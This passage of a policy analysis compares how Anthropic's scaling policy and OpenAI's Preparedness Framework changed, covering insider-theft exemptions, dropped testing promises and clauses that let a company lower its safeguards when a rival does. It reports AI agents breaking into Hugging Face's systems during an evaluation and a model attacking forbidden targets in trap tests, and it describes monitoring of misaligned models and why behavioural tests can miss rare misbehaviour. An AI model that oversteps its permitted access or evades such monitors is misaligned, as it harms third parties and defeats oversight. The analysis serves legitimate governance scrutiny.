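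Anthropic's reason, given in a change log reprinted in version 2.2, is that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Under version 2.1, for example, a model could need ASL-4 security without needing ASL-4 deployment safeguards. Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) needs ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. A model that dramatically accelerates progress (AI R&D-5) needs at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic also added a threshold for substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme (CBRN-4), which it expected to require ASL-4 for both security and deployment.

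This explains why Anthropic no longer wanted to define a whole level at once, but not why it stopped promising to write the tests in advance, which it could have done for each threshold in turn. The timing matters because a company that writes the tests after it has the model may already know roughly how the model will score and what the company would lose from a bad result.

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported the change in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. He argued that Anthropic had promised not to release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4, and had now released one without publicly doing so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that its October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did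 define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely updated the article but maintained that the tests promised in 2023 were missing.

Anthropic is right about the thresholds. Version 2.2 even gives a working definition of CBRN-4, the ability to enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. But the policy does not include the tests, as Lovely says. Anthropic also had not yet described the ASL-4 safeguards, though it had probably never promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

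The spokesperson's first reply is the weakest part of Anthropic's defence. The October 2024 revision did change what the levels meant, but according to Anthropic's own log, the company decided in March 2025 not to keep the promise. By then Claude Opus 4 was less than eight weeks from release and presumably well into training. Calling the old policy outdated also doesn't answer Lovely's complaint that Anthropic withdrew a promise shortly before it had to be met.

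The word "quietly" fits the summary on Anthropic's website but not the policy document itself. In the document's change log, Anthropic states that it had dropped the promise and explains why, which is enough to meet the Seoul commitment to publish changes with reasons. In the website summary, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new thresholds and the new promise to review them, but not the promise that they replaced. Lovely initially missed the disclosure, and anyone who read only the website would have missed it too.

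Lovely also asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, citing the approval process. That process does prevent casual edits, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has no veto in it, and Lovely noted that the trust appeared to be behind schedule in appointing directors to the board.

Version 2.1 seems to be an ordinary revision that also released Anthropic from work it had not finished. In October 2024 the company said it was still defining the thresholds for ASL-4. It added them in March 2025, which made the policy more complete, and dropped its commitment to define the matching tests in advance. Its promise to review all thresholds at each upgrade has a similar aim but applies later and is less specific.

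### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the model had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Obsolete. He said the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use the model to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu".

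Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule out the danger. It therefore called the new safeguards "precautionary and provisional" and left open a return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. The safeguards included classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also improved its detection of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions, and offered rewards to people who reported them. It also applied the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model weights.

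Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it would treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise, and it applied that rule at a major launch, when ignoring the doubt would have been easier. This is the best evidence that the policy could constrain the company. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 security required.

### Which insiders does ASL-3 security have to stop?

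The ASL-3 security standard covers theft of model weights by criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, among others. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic committed in a footnote to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it committed to mitigating "basic insider risk" and excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

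An insider counts as "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of their technical skill. An engineer with the right permissions qualifies even if they know little about security. The standard therefore no longer requires protection against the people best placed to steal the model.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that require ASL-3 security. For biological and similar weapons, it argued that the main danger is many people getting access to a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats all of the model's restrictions) than through theft. The relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. For automated AI research,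 Anthropic said the danger generally comes from the model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

The argument about weapons has some merit, because a universal jailbreak for a popular model could reach thousands of people in days, whereas a thief might keep the weights or sell them to a single buyer. The number of possible thieves is only part of the risk, though. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but one thief who publishes the weights gives everyone permanent access to a model whose safeguards they can remove. Anthropic wrote in version 1.0 that a stolen ASL-3 model would carry "a significant risk of catastrophe via weaponized misuse".

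The risk also depends on how many employees "relatively few" means, and Anthropic gave no number in the change log. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does it is then 0.2% with 20 people and almost 5% with 500.

Soon after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, noted that Anthropic hadn't explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. He suggested that if the phrase covers every way of working with the weights except through a tightly restricted interface, a large share of the technical staff could be exempt.

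He also doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime, as the standard still requires, without protecting against its own staff, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. This objection is strong even though the standard, strictly read, still covers a criminal with a stolen account as an outside attacker. Many of the controls that would stop that criminal, such as requiring a second person to approve access, would also stop a dishonest employee. If Anthropic has those controls, it had less need for the exclusion, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see how it meets the rest of the standard.

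In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 security, which included approval by more than one person and replaced persistent, high-privilege access to model weights with temporary access that gave staff as few permissions as possible. Anthropic may well have put all of this in place by May 2025, and in version 2.2 it said it would keep improving its protection against insiders. But after the change, Anthropic would not breach its policy if these measures were inadequate against staff with access.

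Greenblatt was more critical of the reason about AI research. He argued that a stolen model that can do a junior researcher's work could help a hostile or less careful developer catch up, whatever the model does inside Anthropic. ASL-3 security would also have to protect models well beyond that level, until they reached AI R&D-5 or another threshold with stricter requirements. Anthropic's earlier texts support him. In 2023 it guessed that ASL-4 might include models whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program", and in 2024 it expected the AI research threshold to require protection against theft by states.

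This part of the dispute had little bearing on Claude Opus 4, which triggered ASL-3 because of weapons risks, but it became more relevant as later models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, and by July it had reached version 3.4.

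### Had Anthropic met the old standard?

Greenblatt's most serious suspicion was that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the footnote. Its policy required ASL-3 security, or equally good temporary measures, as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model needed that level of security. He asked why Anthropic would lower the standard a week before the launch if its security already met the old one.

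He acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company then covered until the change took effect. It might also have decided that the model needed ASL-3 only after 14 May, in which case it would have complied but made the decision very close to the launch. Or Anthropic may have wanted a clearer rule, since nobody can say exactly when a company has mitigated "most" insider risk. The new footnote is clearer, but Anthropic could have defined its terms without excluding everyone who can request access, and it didn't give clarity as its reason.

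This change looks more like the result of pressure to launch than any other in the three revisions. Anthropic loosened the rule just before it first applied, without adding anything to compensate. It also stood to benefit, because strict controls on access to model weights can slow research. Its reasons are specific, which would normally suggest ordinary revision, but they conflict with what it wrote about theft in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic met its duty to be open by publishing the change with a marked-up copy of the text, though "minor" understates an exemption of unknown size.

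Pressure to launch doesn't necessarily come from competitors, though. A company without rivals would also dislike delaying a finished product over a footnote, and Anthropic's explanation of the change doesn't mention another company. Greenblatt thought that somewhat weaker security for Claude Opus 4 wasn't very dangerous in itself, and that other companies had made weaker security commitments. He was more worried that outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had complied. They would need to know when Anthropic decided that the model required ASL-3 and whether its security met the old footnote's terms on that day, but the change log doesn't include either fact.

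## What did OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework remove and add?

OpenAI replaced its framework all at once, whereas Anthropic changed its policy in small steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was in place for almost sixteen months until the company published version 2 on 15 April 2025, shortly before releasing its o3 model. Version 2 has a change log with twelve entries, and the last column of the table shows which changes the log covers.

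| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | In the change log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical | Yes |
| Release | Allowed if the model scores medium or lower with its safeguards on | Allowed at High or Critical if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | In part |
| Further development | Allowed if the model scores high or lower with its safeguards on | At Critical, halted until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No |
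| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological risk | Tracked | Research category | Yes |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Research category | Yes |
| Models fine-tuned for misuse | Tested | Tested "if the weights will be released" | No |
| Routine tests | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Automated, before each covered release, with deeper tests on request | In part |
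| Outside checks | Independent audits of scores and safeguards | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | No |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, on critical models | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability | No |

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it had learned from its own testing, from outside experts and from the field. In the framework itself, OpenAI said that its models would soon be able to cause severe harm, so it had to plan real safeguards, and that it was releasing models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. Most of these reasons are too general to explain much about why a particular clause changed. The main exception is OpenAI's statement that its old way of checking safeguards was flawed.

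### Could OpenAI now release riskier models?

Under the beta, OpenAI scored each model twice in every risk category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower. It could keep developing a model that scored high, but if a model scored critical, it could only work on making it safer. For biological and similar weapons, a medium score meant that the model could help experts create a known threat, and a high score meant that it could help someone who had taken an introductory biology course do so.

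In version 2, OpenAI rates only the model's underlying ability and separately judges whether the safeguards are good enough. This difference matters for the most alarming claim about the rewrite. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate precautions, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium.

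That comparison mixes two scales. The old ceiling of medium applied to a model with safeguards in place, while the new High rating describes the model without them. Under the beta framework, OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying risk once safeguards had lowered its score, and OpenAI suggested that restricting access to trusted parties might lower the score enough.

Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But version 2 allows OpenAI to release a Critical model whatever its rivals have done, if it judges the safeguards sufficient. A rival's release may, under certain conditions, let OpenAI lower its safeguards.

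Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called the new rule both "a rather large retreat" and "not a functional change". The rule says OpenAI will add safeguards to dangerous models and release them, which the beta had always permitted. Mowshowitz considered this a retreat because he had hoped that OpenAI would find its safeguards inadequate once it had to write down its plan, and would then hold those models back.

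OpenAI changed how it judges safeguards. Under the beta version of the framework, it reran the same tests on the model with safeguards in place. A model can look safe on such a test by refusing direct requests for dangerous help, even if a determined attacker could get around the refusals. Zach Stein-Perlman, writing as ailabwatch in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the old approach "deeply confused", although the beta told testers to look for the worst known case.

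Version 2 replaces the second score with a Safeguards Report. In it, OpenAI lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each to specific protections, gives evidence of how well these work and estimates the remaining risk. This is a better method because it requires OpenAI to consider how an attacker would proceed. It also addresses a specific defect, as one would expect from an ordinary revision.

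The weakness is that the standard for safeguards is vague. "Medium" had a written definition in each category, but OpenAI doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" or say, for instance, whether getting past the safeguards should take an expert ten hours or ten weeks. Stein-Perlman points out that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger, so the phrase adds almost nothing. Overall, he called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate".

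The text shows that OpenAI removed the limit that outsiders could have used to judge a release, but not that OpenAI decided to accept more risk.

OpenAI said it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. That's odd, since medium was the highest score at which it could release a model. The limit is arguably unchanged, because "medium or below" and "below High" mean the same thing. But the old scale also showed when a model moved from low to medium, and Mowshowitz had used it to estimate how far a model was from danger.

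### Some thresholds rose and others fell

OpenAI also redefined the risk levels. Under the beta, a model that enabled "anyone" to create a known biological or chemical threat was Critical, so OpenAI would have had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the score. In version 2, that ability counts only as High. A model that helps an expert develop a new but not highly dangerous threat was High under the beta, but version 2 includes it at neither level. Version 2 is laxer on these two points, although its wording is clearer and Mowshowitz thought the biological thresholds had been strengthened.

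In cybersecurity, the Critical threshold became easier to reach, which makes the rule stricter. The beta required a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires it to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can still also reach the threshold by inventing and carrying out a new kind of attack when given a high-level goal. The change could matter because no model may ever be able to break every piece of software, whereas the newer wording is close to what OpenAI later said about Astra. Mowshowitz, however, called the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged.

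The thresholds for AI research moved the other way. Under the beta, a model was critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, and OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a way to halve the computation needed. Version 2 sets the threshold at a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or at progress five times as fast as in 2024, such as a new generation of models every four weeks, sustained for several months. Three months at that pace would produce three generations before OpenAI knew that the model had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thought at least four more likely, because each generation would speed up the next. The speed test is only a backstop to the first test, but it would give a very late warning.

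### Which dangers still count?

OpenAI now includes a danger in its tracked categories only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed these five criteria and that its own new reports parallel Anthropic's. Companies evidently borrow from each other both when they add to a framework and when they narrow it.

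Persuasion did not meet the new criteria, and OpenAI argued that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. Under the beta, a model was rated high if it was as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country, and critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. For persuasion, OpenAI now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its guidelines for model behavior, and investigations of misuse.

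Version 2 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The beta defined catastrophic risk in similar terms and still tracked persuasion, so this definition alone doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped the category. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is a more likely reason, since a society can in principle correct a false belief. Mowshowitz also suspected this criterion, but replied that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people not to correct the belief.

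Other critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn thought it was the wrong time to stop. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, saying persuasion is hard to measure before release and less clear-cut than helping someone build a weapon. Removing persuasion also seemed right to Stein-Perlman, though he was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by models.

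The defence is reasonable on measurement, but a usage policy isn't equivalent to a threshold, because it doesn't change what the model can do and OpenAI can enforce it only after release. Fortune's report that OpenAI would stop assessing persuasion before release is slightly overstated. OpenAI said it would continue to study persuasive capabilities, but the framework no longer requires a test for them or allows a bad result to stop a launch.

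In May 2026 OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" among the risks covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal obligations. OpenAI notes there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so the company can assess manipulation for regulators and still leave it out of its own rules.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new list of research categories, which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It said that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce material, and that it can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. This was the least disputed removal. Mowshowitz accepted it because he considers biological weapons by far the biggest of these threats.

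He objected much more to moving autonomous replication to the same list. OpenAI said the threat wasn't yet understood well enough to track. Anthropic had also downgraded it six months before, but kept it as a checkpoint for more testing. OpenAI instead lists making replication a tracked category again as a potential response. If a model showed the ability, OpenAI would first have to write the thresholds, and the model might already have crossed them.

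### Fine-tuned models and faster tests

In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place. Version 2 dropped this requirement. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and a malicious user could use it to remove a model's refusals or improve its skill at a harmful task. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

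Adler was right on both counts, with one exception. Under version 2, tests should match the access an attacker would have, for example by including fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". OpenAI tests other models using a version that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. If it later lets customers fine-tune a model, it must consider whether its existing reports still apply. In the log entry on testing, OpenAI mentions "a range of techniques" but not the dropped promise, and gives no reason for dropping it. This falls short of its commitment in Seoul to explain such changes.

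Matching tests to the access users are expected to have makes sense for ordinary customers, but it doesn't account well for theft. A High rating also requires OpenAI to protect the model's weights more strongly, and a thief who had the weights could fine-tune the model freely. Tests without fine-tuning could therefore rate a model below High even though a thief could raise its capabilities to that level.

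Stein-Perlman says OpenAI had already ignored the old promise, so the rewrite may have changed less in practice than on paper. If he's right, OpenAI broke the promise while it was still in force, and the rewrite made the text match what the company was already doing.

As OpenAI prepared to release the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model, it tested whether malicious fine-tuning could bring the model to High capability. The tests covered biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, but not AI self-improvement. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's testing methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

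The rewrite also changed the beta's testing schedule, which called for a round of tests each time a model's effective compute doubled. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a model during development if its forecasts justify doing so, and otherwise before release. It runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance, and if a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that nothing more is needed.

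OpenAI said it needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", which is the closest it came to giving commercial speed as a reason for the rewrite. But a company may want to release models quickly even without competitors, and automated tests of every release may catch more problems than expert studies of only some releases. Mowshowitz accepted automated tests as a complement to expert work but thought relying on them alone near a threshold was very unwise. He also noted that OpenAI had recently released models after very short testing periods.

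Stein-Perlman wanted a safety buffer, meaning an allowance for abilities that better testing would reveal. OpenAI concedes that any single test gives a lower bound on what a model can do and says it takes this into account, but it doesn't say how large an allowance it makes.

### Protection against the model itself

The most important addition concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. The beta covered this in one sentence about critical models. Version 2 requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI reasoned that a model skilled at hacking could break out of its restrictions and undermine every other protection. The change log doesn't mention this addition, so not everything it omits is something OpenAI might have wanted to hide.

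OpenAI can meet the requirement by arguing that the model can't act on its own, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitoring would catch misbehaviour, or that the model lacks the access to do harm. Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to internal use but thought some of the suggested evidence was poor, because a model that misbehaved only rarely, or only when it mattered, could pass any number of behavioural tests. He was also concerned that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that clearly triggers these safeguards, and Mowshowitz agreed.

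In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rule on "large-scale internal deployment" didn't clearly cover evaluations. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools.

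### Who can set the framework aside?

Version 2's appendix on decisions best supports Coggins and colleagues' conclusion that the framework guarantees no mitigation. It lets the chief executive, or someone they name, accept any remaining risk and act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can overrule these decisions. Mowshowitz objected to the same passage, but it isn't new. The statement that the group could not "filibuster" appeared in the same words in the beta.

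The checks on that power got weaker. The beta promised to send the board documentation without being asked, and to give the board and management monthly reports on risk. Version 2 gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and the right to request reports. In the beta, OpenAI also promised that independent auditors would check its scores and safeguards. Stein-Perlman says OpenAI ignored that promise too, and calls the new promise "weaker but more honest". However, employees can now request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

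The beta also gave much of the daily work to a named Preparedness team. Version 2 doesn't mention the team, so disbanding it would contradict the beta but not version 2. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Astra and the Critical rule

The beta already restricted development before version 2 introduced its halt at Critical capability. The beta was stricter in one way, because it required OpenAI to have safeguards in place, while version 2's halt provision only requires OpenAI to specify them. However, another passage in version 2 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Together, the two passages mean that OpenAI must stop development, write the safeguards standard and then meet it.

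The beta included a hypothetical example of the rule, in which a forecast shows that a model still in training will reach critical cyber capability within six months. OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place, and seeks an outside audit before developing the model to that level. Under Version 2, forecasts should still lead to extra safeguards, but the halt applies to models that have reached Critical. Mowshowitz warned in 2025 that a pause has to begin before a model reaches the capability.

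OpenAI had much less notice with Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before based on tests from the past few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

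OpenAI attributes a two-week halt in some frontier training that summer, including part of Astra's, to the Hugging Face incident rather than to the framework. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. On 18 August OpenAI reported that some Astra training met the new requirements and was continuing, while many other Astra workloads were still on hold.

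By then OpenAI had described many of the safeguards it wanted in place. It isolated risky work so that a single breach should not be enough to reach the internet. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems to investigate. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff receive an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers.

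OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place. Four days later, it placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

Whether this sequence satisfied the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied from the formal decision on 1 September, OpenAI had already specified its safeguards and didn't have to halt development. If it applied from 7 August, some development of Astra continued while OpenAI was still strengthening its controls, and OpenAI complied only if the controls already in force met a Critical standard. Version 2 lists security practices for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI's posts describe aims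 and measures but not the criteria for judging them sufficient, so outsiders can't determine whether it complied.

Because of the rule, OpenAI still delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, then to more people doing defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The wider rollout began on 3 September, according to AFP.

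The published evidence that these safeguards suffice is mixed. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The case for release therefore depends heavily on safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and access limits.

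OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That's a large improvement, but even never doing so in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Stein-Perlman's point about rare misbehaviour also applies.

OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August, but on 1 September *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version by 18 November, when it described its newer practices in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In the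 same post, OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 version makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered release.

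## When may a company lower its safeguards because a rival has?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published competitor clauses that let them relax their own safeguards if a rival behaves recklessly. Even if a company never uses such a clause, outsiders can learn from it which promises the company is willing to keep even if its rivals don't. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and made most of its duty to pause depend on its competitors.

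### From emergency exit to footnote

When METR introduced safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested that a company might keep building more capable models if its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

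Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception. It said the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Williams and Freund quote this wording in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI. According to *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, this was the only case in which Anthropic's policy mentioned communicating with governments.

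Anthropic replaced that clause with a much broader one in version 2.0, in October 2024. The new clause appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as footnote 17, attached to the rule on changing the policy. Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world. The clause no longer requires a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe, so a respectable competitor with weak security could qualify.

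OpenAI's clause is section 4.3 of its 2025 framework, titled "Marginal risk", meaning the risk a company adds to what others already impose. The table compares this clause with Anthropic's footnote and the rule that replaced the footnote in 2026.

| | Anthropic, footnote 17 | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | OpenAI has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small share of it |
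| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board may reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the argument plays a major role |
| Disclosure | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's own, and press the US government to act | Announce the change and share evidence that OpenAI is still more protective than the rival | Compare its models and safeguards with competitors', and explain the effect on the decision, the benefits and its efforts to get regulation |
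| Floor | None stated | Above the rival's level, with no meaningful increase in overall risk | ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons |

OpenAI set itself stricter conditions than Anthropic did in the footnote. Anthropic could act on a forecast, while OpenAI has to confirm what a rival has already done. Anthropic also wrote that it might lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It assumed the increase would be small, whereas OpenAI must assess it each time.

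OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking section 4.3. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. That baseline includes rivals' dangerous models and whatever is publicly known about their safeguards, so a careless rival could make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient. Section 4.3's floor and its duty to announce a change would not apply, although OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

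Google DeepMind and Meta allowed for rivals' actions less directly in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind included a general caveat that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Meta's most severe category covers models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could arguably leave the category if a rival releases a model that enables the same catastrophe.

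OpenAI and Anthropic avoided that problem by comparing their models with what was available in a fixed year. For its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't make a model count as less dangerous, though it can still affect which safeguards the company requires.

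### How much danger does one company's restraint remove?

An example with invented numbers illustrates the case for a competitor clause. Company A's strong safeguards keep the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack using its model at 0.1%. Weaker safeguards would raise it to 2%, so the strong ones prevent 1.9 percentage points of risk. Then company B releases an equally capable model with hardly any protection, which creates a risk of 5%.

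Most attackers who could get past A's weaker safeguards can now use B's model instead. If nine in ten of the attacks that A's strong safeguards prevent would happen anyway, keeping those safeguards lowers the total risk by only 0.19 percentage points, from 5.29% to about 5.1%. That is less than 4% of the total risk. A still pays for the safeguards and annoys legitimate users whose requests they block. It could arguably do more good by spending the money on defences against the attacks that B has made possible.

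This is a serious argument, but 0.19 points is small only in comparison with the risk B has created. If an attack would kill a million people, A's decision adds 1,900 expected deaths a year. OpenAI's test is whether a change would "meaningfully increase the overall risk", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether "meaningfully" refers to the share of the total risk or to the number of deaths.

The result also depends heavily on how many attackers would have switched to B. If only half would have switched, weaker safeguards would add 0.95 points, five times as much. Some attackers might not switch because B's model is less capable, harder to obtain, or unavailable in their country. A company invoking a clause would have to estimate the share who would switch, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a method for doing that.

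The argument is much weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. If A's model has a 1% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, B's carelessness does not reduce that chance. If B's model has the same chance, the risk of at least one disaster is about 2%, and A can remove half of that risk. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all the safeguards OpenAI requires "in that capability area", which for cybersecurity include protection against a misaligned model.

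### What happens when several companies reason this way?

A company that wants to launch a model is a poor judge of whether a rival's conduct justifies lowering its own safeguards. It usually can't see the rival's internal controls, and it benefits from assuming they are weak. Williams and Freund warn that relying on a clause that allows this gives a company an incentive to argue that its added risk is small even when it isn't. IAPS wanted a government or industry body to standardise how companies define their risk thresholds, which would help with part of the problem, but a company would still need trustworthy information about its competitors.

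Small additions also accumulate. If five companies each add 0.19 points, the total rises by 0.95 points, though each can truthfully say it added little. The total would probably be lower for misuse, since attackers gain less from a fifth unprotected model than from a second, but that reduction doesn't apply to loss of control. Each company also compares itself with a baseline that the others have raised.

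How far a company could lower its safeguards depends on the minimum its policy sets. Suppose three companies have safeguards of strength 10, 8 and 2 on a common scale. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the two stricter companies could lower theirs only to just above 2, if they met the other conditions, so the least careful company would effectively set the standard for everyone.

Anthropic's footnote had no such stopping point. A company with safeguards at 10 could have responded to a rival at 8 by dropping to 6, and the rival could then have dropped to 4. The footnote applied only if there was a serious risk to the world, which should have ruled out trivial cases, but Anthropic would have decided what counted as serious.

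A threat to match a rival's cuts could also discourage the rival from making them, as in the repeated version of the payoff table above. This works only if the rival knows how the company will respond and has something to lose. Neither clause works well as a threat, because under both the company only "might" or "could" respond.

Neither company seems to have cited its clause to justify a major release. Anthropic's change log up to April 2026 records no use of footnote 17, and when Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security in May 2025, it gave reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment under section 4.3, and it justified releasing Astra by saying its own safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether rivals' models had influenced that judgement through section 4.2.

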